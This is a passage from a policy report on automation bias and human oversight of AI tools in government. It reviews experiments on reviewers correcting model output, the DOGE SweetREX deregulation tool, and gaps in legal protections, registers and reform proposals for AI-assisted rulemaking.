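| Who made the estimate | Average mark | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 0.756 | 17.7% |
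| People who saw the model's estimate | 0.786 | 14.8% |
| The model alone | 0.807 | 10.1% |

Seeing the model's estimate closed almost 60% of the gap between people's average score and the model's. But people would have done better still by copying the model, so on balance their corrections made its answers worse. They could not tell how accurate the model had been on the cases they saw, and the more confident they were, the worse they tended to do. When the model's estimate was higher than their own, they moved 68% of the way towards it for Black defendants and 54% for white defendants.

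These participants were not judges, and the task favoured the software. The researchers had trained the model on thousands of similar cases, while the participants saw only a short profile. A judge may know something that the model does not. The result is good evidence that laypeople are poor at correcting a prediction, but much weaker evidence about a planner correcting a paragraph on zoning.

*The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* reports a second experiment by Green and Chen that year, which tested whether a better design would help. In it, 1,156 people judged defendants and 732 judged loan applicants. Some made their own estimate before seeing the model's, some saw an explanation of the model's estimate, and some learned the true outcome after each case. Estimating first gave the most accurate answers in both settings, but learning the outcomes gave no reliable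 improvement. No design led people to rely less on the model when it was less accurate.

### Would better reviewers do better?

Defenders of human review can argue that these experiments tested it under poor conditions. A department can choose reviewers who know the subject, train them, give them enough time, and let them reject any output. Green accepts that such measures may help and calls the limit of human oversight an open empirical question.

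Some evidence suggests that people with relevant expertise or training are less likely to follow wrong AI advice. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. All four that found none tested experts on tasks from their own work, while several of the nine used online workers with no stake in the answer. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), West Point cadets followed wrong AI advice in an identification task about 8% of the time, compared with 18% for the general public. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* gave trainee radiologists risk estimates written by a language model and found much less bias in those with more training, but its sample of 20 was very small.

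Experience does not always protect people, however. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. These are the shares of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

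| Radiologists | When the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Even the most experienced of these radiologists, who read mammograms for a living, got more than half of the affected cases wrong. Nearly a third of the later suggestions were wrong, which is probably more than a hospital would tolerate. A more accurate product might do less harm overall, but radiologists might also trust it more.

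Giving reviewers authority to overrule the model seems to be the least useful of the proposed remedies. Judges can ignore a risk score completely, and Green's evidence shows that they often do so in the wrong cases. Time to review probably matters more, but agencies hope to save time by using the model. Green also raises a more basic problem. Agencies usually buy software because it does something better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to check it. With language models, the advantage is often speed, and a thorough check uses up the time saved.

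*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the strength of automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. An agency therefore cannot safely assume that a result from radiology, good or bad, will hold for its own analysts.

### Caseworkers with a chatbot

The most relevant experiment on how professionals use a language model's advice took place in Los Angeles between May and July 2025. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) gave 125 caseworkers from non-profit organisations 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about food stamps, a US benefit that helps people buy groceries. One question was whether a client could deduct the cost of travel to a medical appointment, which depends on the client's age and disability status. The caseworkers had an average of four years of experience.

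Some caseworkers worked alone, and the others saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. To control how often the chatbot was wrong, the researchers wrote its suggestions in advance and had experts verify them.

| Chatbot's accuracy | Caseworkers | Caseworkers' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 31 | 49% |
| 53–73% | 26 | 57% |
| 80–93% | 17 | 73% |
| 96–100% | 51 | 76% |

Even the worst chatbots improved the caseworkers' answers on average, which matters because a wrong answer could cost a family money for food.

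The caseworkers were much worse at catching errors. On the easiest questions, a wrong suggestion cut their accuracy by two-thirds. If 75% of caseworkers would answer such a question correctly on their own, only about 25% would after seeing a wrong suggestion. Wrong suggestions must have led many caseworkers away from the answer they would otherwise have given.

Caseworkers also rejected good advice. When every suggestion was correct, they still got only 65% of the hardest questions right, though this was far above the 22% they got right alone. Gosciak and colleagues call this an "AI underreliance plateau". Simply telling staff to be more sceptical could therefore backfire, because they would reject more correct answers along with the wrong ones.

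With the better chatbots, an agency would have got more correct answers by relying on the chatbot alone than by using the caseworkers' answers. This is a reasonable argument for automating some factual questions about benefits, whose answers experts can verify in advance. It does not extend to choosing between a car park and rent grants, because nobody has a verified answer to check that choice against.

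The experiment may understate what careful review can achieve. Most guidance recommends that reviewers open the original rules, but the researchers asked the caseworkers not to look anything up. More than a third of the caseworkers also failed an attention check. Gosciak and colleagues kept their answers in the main results because caseworkers have many demands on their attention in real life too.

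Studies of doctors suggest that these problems are not specific to benefits. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which physicians showed significant automation bias when a leading language model was wrong. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes another trial, in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnoses, even though the model did well by itself. The same paper mentions work suggesting that models help more when users are also trained in AI.

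### Central bankers with GPT-4o

*Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context* (Fitzpatrick, Kelly and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 143 staff at the Central Bank of Ireland, whose work is closer to policy. Some staff answered questions about an insurance company's long financial report, and others analysed a large set of insurance data. For each task, one group had a tool built on GPT-4o and the other did not.

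The group with the tool scored 17% higher on the report and finished it in 33 minutes instead of 50. But it scored 12% lower on the data and saved no significant amount of time there. People who had done worst on an earlier test gained most from the document tool.

The trial measured the quality of the finished work, not how many of the tool's errors staff noticed. But errors evidently remained in the data task, where staff with the tool averaged 32.3 points out of 40, compared with 36.5 for staff without it. Current models are much better at data analysis than GPT-4o, so this result may well not hold today.

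In the document task, staff with the tool did well when the answer was in one section of the report, but did worse than colleagues without it when they had to collect information from throughout the report. An official who asks how many beds a shelter needs may need only one passage, but comparing a car park with rent grants requires information from many places, and the official may not notice that a tool has used only some of them.

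### Why a fluent text is harder to check than a score

A risk score is a single claim, so an official can estimate the risk before seeing the score, the design that worked best in 2019, and then compare the two numbers. An options paper is harder to check this way because it may contain 50 claims, some of them correct, and its worst fault may be an omission. The closest equivalent is the Canadian advice to form a view before asking a model for ideas.

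*Fostering effective hybrid human-LLM reasoning and decision making* points out that officials also need to know the subject to spot a well-written error. Those who most need the model's help are therefore the worst placed to check it. Fluent text plausibly makes automation bias worse than a score alone does, but *Augmentation or erosion?* found no studies that had tested this directly.

An advantage of text is that an official can often trace a claim to its source. Ease of checking seems to matter, since *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to software more when its output is harder to verify.

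Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at Australia's national science agency, compared three ways of helping people check a language model's answers. The model had extracted the answers from articles about threatened animals, and they covered details such as where a study took place and what it found. The researchers had made about 30% of the answers wrong. One group of participants checked them against the full article, another against the three paragraphs that best matched each answer, and a third against a model's explanation of why each answer was right.

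People who had the paragraphs worked faster than those with the full article and judged the answers about as accurately. The explanations also saved time, but people who read them accepted more wrong answers. Preliminary evidence suggests that this over-reliance was worse for complex answers.

The explanations were at an unfair disadvantage because the model was prompted to justify each answer, whether or not it was true. A model that looked for reasons to doubt an answer might help people more. Still, many officials will ask a chatbot to explain its recommendation, and they will probably get a confident justification. A department buying a tool for policy staff should therefore prefer one that displays the original passages.

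Passages are less useful for catching omissions. A passage might confirm that a shelter has 40 beds when, according to another page of the same report, half of them close in summer. Irons and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people who saw extracts worked faster but missed more key information than people who searched the full text. Someone still has to read the full document to check an important claim.

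### Who gets the careful review

Outside experiments, the amount of human review can vary within a single process. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, gathered evidence from more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. Its report *Recruitment rewired* finds that many employers who use automated recruitment tools are probably making decisions without meaningful human involvement.

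ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports that most of the employers thought their software only supported decisions. They required managers to look at candidates' scores and choose who went through to the next stage, but managers were unlikely to look closely at people with low scores. One case study describes software that rates candidates red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review everyone, but concentrates on the greens, looks at some of the ambers, and rejects the reds after a glance. A strong candidate whom the software wrongly rated red would have almost no chance of going through.

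The ICO's *Key findings* describes a conflict between efficiency and proper review, which was most noticeable when employers were rejecting people. It gives the example of a company that receives about 10,000 applications for 100 jobs. Spending one minute on each would take 167 hours, or more than four weeks of one person's time, and companies buy screening software to avoid that work.

These findings come from volunteers, not an audit, and the ICO did not investigate what happened to individual candidates. They still give a reason to be careful with surveys about human review, because the recruiters would probably have said that they checked too. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) cites a survey in which 84% of organisations using AI said they checked its outputs, 67% reported significant checking, and only 2% had no oversight.

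Policy teams face the same temptation when software ranks studies by relevance or sorts consultation replies. Analysts will tend to read the top of the list, where mistakes do the least harm because they can discard an irrelevant study. They may never read a useful study ranked near the bottom. Random checks of low-ranked items, like Canada's checks on employment insurance claims, would at least show how often this happens.

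### Two documents with invented sources

In 2026, the South African government withdrew its draft national AI policy because the draft contained fictitious references. The Cabinet had approved it before publication, according to johanosteyn's blog post *AI Hallucinations Have Moved From the Chatbot to the Cabinet Room*. Cabinet approval is a political check, and nobody expects ministers to look up footnotes. The department that prepared the draft should have opened every reference before sending it to them. The problem became public only after the government had published the document.

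In the Australian case, the consulting firm Deloitte delivered a report to the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations in 2025. The report covered the system that enforces welfare recipients' obligations. Hutchinson and Booton (2026), in a law firm's briefing, write that it contained numerous AI-generated errors, including fabricated references. Christopher Rudge, a University of Sydney academic who works on welfare law, noticed the fabricated references after the department published the report. Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee of about US$290,000.

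Both Deloitte and the department should have caught these errors. Deloitte was responsible for checking its work before delivering it, and the department could have looked up a few references before accepting it. Each may have relied on the other to catch the errors. A department that pays for expert analysis can easily assume that checking the sources is part of the service.

Invented references are among the easiest mistakes to find, since anyone can search for a title. If nobody did that, probably nobody checked whether the real sources supported what the documents claimed. These two cases became known partly because the documents were public and the errors were easy to prove, so they do not show that invented sources are the most common error. A misleading summary in a private briefing could do more harm without anyone outside the department hearing about it.

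### Making an agency prove that review works

Green's proposed alternative is "institutional oversight", a two-stage process in which an agency has to justify a system before using it. Green does not want governments to remove the human and let the software decide.

In the first stage, the agency explains in writing why the system is suitable. Some uses would be prohibited however accurate the software was, and Green suggests police use of facial recognition as an example. For other uses, how work should be divided between people and software depends on how much discretion the decision needs and how strongly rigorous tests support trusting the software.

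| | Little discretion needed | Much discretion needed |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy software | People decide, with software only where research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
| More trustworthy software | Software decides most or all cases | People decide, with software only where research shows a benefit |

If the agency wants people to oversee the software, it has to show that they can. Green recommends testing the arrangement with laypeople first, then with the staff who will use it, and adopting it only if it improves decisions. The agency would then keep monitoring how people use the software. None of the 41 policies in the survey required such a test in advance.

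In the second stage, the agency publishes its justification, and the public or an elected body has to approve it. Green suggests cities follow Cambridge, Massachusetts, where departments need the City Council's approval before using surveillance technology. National agencies could invite public comments, as US agencies do for new regulations.

Green designed this for decisions about individuals, but much of it would work for policy. Choosing between the car park and the grants needs a lot of discretion, so people should make the choice and use a model only where it demonstrably helps. Finding the date of a shelter count needs almost no discretion. An agency would therefore have to classify each task separately, because policymaking as a whole doesn't fit in any one cell of the table.

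Public approval for every summarising tool would probably be too slow, and a council would soon stop reading the applications. Testing the reviewers takes much less work. Suppose a department plants six errors in each of ten old options papers, such as a wrong figure, a misread study or a missing option. Ten analysts then review one paper each in the time they would normally have. If they catch 45 of the 60 errors, review removes about three-quarters of errors like these. If a model typically makes four such errors per paper, about one will remain after review.

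The department could then decide whether to allow more time, add a second reviewer or keep the model away from that task. A second reviewer would catch three-quarters of the remaining errors only if the two reviewers tended to miss different ones, which is unlikely when some errors are harder to spot. It would also help to have another group of analysts write papers without the model for comparison, because the Los Angeles experiment showed that people can miss many errors and still do better work with a model than without one.

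Analysts who know they are taking a test will probably be more careful than usual, so the test would overestimate how many errors they normally catch. It also covers only errors that its designers thought of. They cannot, for example, deliberately leave out a fact that nobody in the department knows.

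## Which protections are missing when a model helps to make policy?

Each of the eight protections below is required by law in at least one of Canada, the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom when software helps an official refuse somebody a housing benefit. Most are only recommended when a model helps to write the rules for that benefit.

| Protection | Rules for individual decisions | Guidance for policy work |
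|---|---|---|
| Assessment before use | Binding | Advisory, with nothing to trigger it |
| Testing | Binding | Advisory, with no test of local fit |
| Qualified reviewer | Binding | Advisory, with no standard for an adequate review |
| Notice that software was involved | Binding | Advisory |
| Explanation of the software's part | Binding | Advisory |
| Challenge | Binding | Absent |
| Monitoring | Binding | Advisory |
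| Publication | Binding | Binding in the US, but for tools rather than policies |

No protection in the middle column applies everywhere, so the column makes the law look more complete than it is. For example, the EU's new duties do not start until December 2027. The right-hand column also has an exception, because an American agency would have to provide several of these protections if it classed its rule drafting as high-impact.

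### A tool for deleting housing rules

The best-documented American case had a person approving every decision and very little other protection. In summer 2025, the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting unit of the Trump administration, presented a tool called SweetREX to the housing department, HUD. A freedom of information request later produced the instructions for staff, DOGE's *SweetREX Deregulation AI Decision Tool* (2026). The process had five steps:

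1. A language model compares each section of HUD's rules with nine criteria and recommends keeping, deleting or trimming it.
2. Policy staff and lawyers agree or disagree in a spreadsheet.
3. The software drafts the legal documents for the change.
4. After the public has commented, the software groups the arguments, and staff choose which ones belong in the final rule.
5. The software drafts the final rule.

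Some of the criteria are technical, such as whether a rule merely repeats a statute. Others need political judgement, such as whether a rule's costs to private parties appear to outweigh its public benefits.

DOGE told staff they would make all the decisions but should treat deletion as "the default case". A reviewer who agreed with a deletion only had to select "agree". Keeping a section that the tool recommended deleting required a justification of three or four sentences, while deleting one that it recommended keeping required about one sentence.

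DOGE estimated that lawyers would need 0.2 hours per section, down from 10 hours, to analyse and answer more than 100,000 comments. Ascher and Lewis, in *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI*, estimate that this would leave about a hundredth of a second per comment. Most comments in a mass campaign are copies, but even if only 1,000 differed, lawyers would have less than a second to review each distinct comment on a rule that deleted one section.

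Nobody has confirmed that HUD changed any rule because of the SweetREX tool. FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD* reports that the department did not answer questions about whether it had deployed the tool. A source familiar with the documents told FedScoop that its use would not be visible in the Federal Register, where agencies publish their rules.

Among other American uses, the evidence is strongest for sorting public comments, a use that agencies themselves report. According to *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (Lee, 2026), the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses a model to judge whether each commenter supports a proposed rule, and the Department of Transportation uses AI agents to categorise comments.

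There is weaker evidence that a model wrote whole rules. Public Citizen's *WaPo* quotes a newspaper report that DOGE's tool wrote "100% of deregulations" at the consumer finance regulator, but that figure seems to come from DOGE's own presentation. The report of an aviation rule drafted with AI relies on the account of one employee whom colleagues had briefed.

### What the guidance leaves out

In Canada, a department must complete an impact assessment when software assists a decision about a client. No comparable rule requires a policy team to consider what its model might get wrong. The American test for high-impact AI could in principle cover policy work, but agencies have not interpreted it that way. The National Law Review reports that the Environmental Protection Agency presumed a tool for reviewing surveillance footage to be high-impact, but did not classify its uses of AI on public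 comments and air-quality standards as high-impact.

There is also no standard for an adequate review. HUD's staff could have passed a simple human-in-the-loop test by clicking "agree" a thousand times. The UK regulator's draft criteria for individual decisions require the reviewer to take the relevant data into account, but they do not apply to rules. The shortage of reviewers makes the problem worse. ProPublica reports that the Department of Transportation has had a net loss of nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 staff, including more than 100 lawyers, while its general counsel wants many more rules and told colleagues "we want good enough".

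A policy team also has no duty to check that a model gives good advice about the place or subject in question, although it could. AEI's *AI Generated Regulation Not Ready for Prime Time Yet* (2025) gave Claude 3.5 a proposed rule on refunds of airline fees, along with all the substantive public comments, and compared its draft of the final rule with the one the Department of Transportation had already written. Claude 3.5 is now very old, so the title may no longer be true. A city could run the same test with a current model and one of its own past consultations.

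The fourth gap is that agencies may not have to keep prompts and outputs. The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, issued in August 2026, says that these are likely to be federal records if an agency saves them in its own system and uses them for official business. Answers that nobody acts on are probably not records. A prompt or draft that is a record may still count as "intermediary", meaning that staff used it to create a later record. An agency may destroy an intermediary record as soon as the later one exists. So an official who asks a model for five possible eligibility rules and develops one into a regulation might then lawfully delete the other four.

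Finally, people affected by a policy have no dependable way to learn what a model contributed, though a lawsuit can reveal it. In 2025, DOGE staff asked ChatGPT to judge in fewer than 120 characters whether each of a set of humanities grants involved diversity programmes, which officials wanted to cut. Newhouse reports that this came to light because of a lawsuit over the cancelled grants. The grant holders could demand a reason because they knew they had lost their funding. If a model had instead suggested a rule that made fewer projects eligible, nobody would have received a cancellation letter that prompted them to ask why.

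### The case for leaving policy alone

There are good arguments against extending the rules for individual decisions to policy. A single official may decide a benefit claim, whereas a regulation usually has to pass lawyers, a minister and a public consultation, sometimes a parliament, and possibly a court. These reviewers judge the content, so they arguably do not need to know who or what wrote the first draft. Ministers have always relied on work by junior staff and consultants, and a bad argument does the same damage whether it comes from ChatGPT or a consultancy.

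Assessing every use would also take a lot of staff time. Suppose a department has 1,000 policy staff who each use a model for five pieces of work a week. Spending an hour assessing each piece would take 5,000 hours a week, the work of about 135 full-time employees. Most of that time would go on assessing summaries and emails that could do little harm.

Extra procedure slows down good rules along with bad ones. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Trump Administration Using AI to Speed Up Deregulatory Effort After Loper Bright* argues that AI is well suited to searching a huge body of regulations for duplication and conflicts with statutes. It also says that a court could strike down a final rule full of errors, which gives agencies a reason to check their work.

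Cost is a convincing reason not to assess every draft. The argument that existing checks are enough is weaker, because ministers and courts mostly examine what reaches them. If a model leaves rent grants out of an options paper, the council will debate the options that remain, such as car parks. People who live in their vehicles also have much less influence over a council than most voters, so political accountability protects them less.

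The comparison with consultants is fair, but it might equally be a reason to disclose what consultants wrote. In an article presented in Legal Theory Blog's *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity* (2026), Bridget Dooling, a law professor at Ohio State University, thinks that the use of contractors had already weakened the assumption that agencies write their own rules, and that AI "undermines it completely".

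### Would ordinary rulemaking duties reveal a model's influence?

US rulemaking law is a good test of the claim that ordinary checks are enough, because it places unusually demanding duties on agencies. The Administrative Procedure Act normally requires an agency to publish a proposed rule, invite comments, consider them, and explain its final decision. A court can set the rule aside if it is "arbitrary" or "capricious", for example because the agency ignored an important part of the problem or gave an explanation that contradicts the evidence.

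#### Giving reasons

Suppose an official accepts Gemini's suggestion that airlines inspect a part every 500 flight hours. If the evidence shows that the part often fails after 300 hours, a pilots' union can challenge the rule without knowing that Gemini was involved. But if the evidence would support any interval from 300 to 700 hours, the agency can defend 500 with reasons it wrote afterwards, perhaps using Gemini again. The duty to give reasons can therefore expose a serious mistake, but many policy choices fall within the range that the law allows, and there the duty does little to show that a model made the choice.

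Courts require agencies that rely on mathematical models to explain their assumptions and methods. Ascher and Lewis, who work for the advocacy group Governing for Impact, argue that the same duty should apply to language models. An agency would then have to explain how it chose and prompted the model, how it checked the outputs and why it considers them reliable.

Ascher and Lewis call their analysis provisional. They mainly consider agencies that rubber-stamp a model's work, and leave open what the law requires when people do substantial work alongside the model. The second situation is probably more common, and it is harder for a court to assess.

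A challenger would have to know about the model to use this argument. Dooling points out that agencies do not acknowledge using AI in specific rules and that readers may not recognise text it wrote. Courts also apply a "presumption of regularity", assuming that officials did their jobs properly unless there is evidence that they did not. A challenger who suspects that a model chose the 500 hours may have no such evidence.

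#### Consulting the public

Consultation is better at catching omissions. If the pilots' union submits a failure report and the agency's response ignores it, the union will notice because it knows what it sent. The union can then argue in court that the agency failed to consider a significant comment. Few other checks in policymaking involve someone outside the government who both knows the missing fact and has a reason to look for it.

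A good response to a comment does not prove that anyone thought about it. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, describes how an agency could appear to comply perfectly by publishing detailed AI-written replies to comments that no official had read in full. At a panel covered by Newhouse, civil rights lawyer Jonathan Walter said that officials could also instruct a model to ignore every comment that mentions race or gender. Affected groups would see that the agency had not answered them without seeing the instruction.

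AI can also distort the comments themselves. In *Don't Believe the Hype*, a memo for the consumer group Public Citizen, Skerry writes that an air pollution authority in Southern California rejected a plan to phase out gas appliances after receiving more than 20,000 AI-generated comments. An accurate AI summary of those comments would still have misled officials about what residents wanted.

#### Keeping records

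Records are the most direct evidence of a model's influence, but agencies may destroy many of them early and can withhold some of those they keep. The HUD documents went to a requester who knew which tool to ask about, yet they do not contain its full prompt. They include a slide advertising more than 8,000 words of "prompt engineering", but the next slide is blank apart from its title and "Exemption 5", the freedom of information exemption that protects internal deliberations.

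American rulemaking duties are fairly good at exposing bad reasons and unanswered comments, but poor at showing whether a model caused them. This matters less if the final rule is sound, but more if a model repeatedly favours one kind of policy. Each rule could then be defensible on its own, and only someone who knew which rules the model had influenced could spot the pattern.

Officials have weaker duties in other policy work. For example, an official who sends an options paper to a minister usually does not have to publish it or respond to anyone's comments.

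### What public registers cover

People could learn from a public register, without suing, that a model was involved. None of the three national registers reliably provides this information for policy work.

According to UKAuthority's *DSIT sets terms for government transparency in use of AI*, UK central government bodies must publish a record for any algorithmic tool that deals directly with the public or "significantly influences decisions made about people", with narrow exemptions. A model that drafts a general eligibility rule does not clearly meet this test. But the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) has published a record for Consult, the tool that sorts consultation replies, so the register includes some policy work. DSIT's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard Hub* recommends the standard to the wider public sector but does not require it.

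Canada's register lists AI systems in use across the federal government. The government doesn't limit that description to systems used for individual decisions, so the register may include policy tools, but the government doesn't promise that it will.

The American inventories have the broadest coverage. Congress requires agencies to list their uses of AI, and the lists include tools for rulemaking. One entry, *Analyzing Public Comments on Proposed Rule* from the Department of Health and Human Services, shows how little an agency can disclose about a tool it lists. The department says that a model tagged comments by topic, sentiment and intent, and wrote first drafts of summaries. It does not name the proposed rule, and it answers "N/A" to most other questions, including whether anyone within the agency could review the model's performance. The department classed the tool as affecting neither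 rights nor safety and retired it in February 2024.

OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026), from the White House budget office, also lets agencies leave out detail by reporting some widely used kinds of AI collectively, and only once even if many offices use them. HUD's inventory does not list SweetREX, which could mean that the department never adopted it or that the inventory is incomplete.

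All three registers are organised by tool. A simple improvement would be for each entry to list the rules and consultations that the tool helped with. The health department could have done this by adding one docket number, the reference that the US government gives each proposed rule.

### Proposals and their costs

Most of the detailed proposals come from American advocacy groups and legal scholars. One of the more practical is Ascher's (2026) essay on Harvard Law School's journals site, *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*. Ascher compares models to capable junior employees whose work a manager has to review, and so argues that an agency should produce no more AI-written text than its staff can properly check. It also should not use a model when checking the answer would take staff as much work as producing it themselves.

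A lawyer can check whether a rule is consistent with one court case that a model cites, but would have to redo the research to check it against every relevant case. Ascher is unsure whether summaries of large comment records can be checked without redoing the work, and suggests comparing a model's summaries of old comments with the agency's own analysis at the time. Ascher does not claim that courts could enforce any of this.

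Ascher's earlier article, *Seeking Disclosure of AI Usage in Agency Rulemaking*, suggests that members of the public use the comment process to ask whether an agency used AI. Governing for Impact did this for a proposed rule on federal employment. Its 11 questions covered the prompts, the outputs, how staff used and checked them, and whether outsiders were involved. An agency probably has to give a reasoned response to a comment that makes legal arguments for disclosure, but that response could be a refusal.

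In *FAR from the APA*, published in Notice & Comment, James Goodwin and Arvind Salem write that agencies usually buy AI as an ordinary commercial product, which makes it hard to demand information that other customers do not get. They want agencies to negotiate contracts for rulemaking tools individually and include terms on training data and audits.

The proposals rarely include cost figures, so the costs below are rough estimates.

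| Proposal | Who makes it | Gap it addresses | Likely cost to an agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add safeguards, such as senior review, when a model informs a rule's substance | Ascher's Harvard essay | No trigger | An hour or more of senior time per use |
| Give reviewers the prompts, and limit AI text to what they can check | Ascher's Harvard essay | No standard for review | Almost nothing for the prompts, but much of the time saved for the limit |
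| Test a tool on past consultations | Ascher's Harvard essay | No test of local fit | Several days per tool, and again when the model changes |
| Write a protocol for every analysis done with a model | Turobov and Coyle, in Leam | No record of prompts | A few hours per analysis, plus staff to test protocols |
| Negotiate contracts with audit terms | Goodwin and Salem, in Notice & Comment | Little knowledge of the model | Perhaps months of delay per purchase |
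| State in each document when and how AI helped | Skerry | No way to learn of the model's part | Under an hour per document, and a higher risk of lawsuits |
| Provide a complaints procedure and a human contact | Skerry | No way to contest it | Staff time that grows with the number of complaints |

The first proposal answers much of the objection about staff time. Suppose a model proposes an option, a number or a choice of evidence in 2% of the 5,000 weekly uses in the department with 1,000 policy staff. Spending one hour on each would take 100 hours a week, the work of fewer than three full-time employees. Officials would have to recognise these uses when they happened, which is easier when the model suggests a number than when its summary omits something.

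Prompts and outputs would also cost little to keep, since a year of one team's text takes up very little storage. Agencies could keep them until the deadline for challenging the rule has passed. The main drawback is that officials may become less candid if they expect a court to read their questions. A government could reduce this problem by keeping the records confidential for a few years while giving auditors immediate access.

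Skerry's disclosure rule would cover any document that AI helped to produce. If nearly every official uses a model to correct grammar, nearly every document will carry the same notice, and readers will learn nothing from it. The CRAFT principles avoid this problem by calling for fuller disclosure when a model contributes to the substance.

Disclosure probably also has to be compulsory, because an agency that volunteers the information gives its opponents an argument to use in court, and it could keep the presumption of regularity by saying nothing. H.R. 67, a bill before Congress, deals with AI in rulemaking, but Skerry describes it as adding AI to the tools agencies may use to review old rules and assess mass comments.

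Goodwin and Salem go too far in saying that agencies generally cannot buy a model as a commercial product, use it in rulemaking and still obey the law. Officials could check the reasons for a rule themselves and find them sound, even if they knew nothing about the model's training. Knowing the training data also would not show them why a model suggested 500 flight hours. An agency would probably learn more by testing the model on past rules, and spend less time than it would negotiating a contract.

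A complaints procedure is the hardest protection to adapt from individual decisions to policymaking, because an agency cannot remake a policy for each person who objects. The agency could instead let anyone submit evidence that the model may have missed, and require the policy team to publish a reply. If a model had suggested the 180-day requirement for the housing benefit, a charity could point out that people who sometimes stay with relatives would never qualify, and ask which other thresholds the team had considered.
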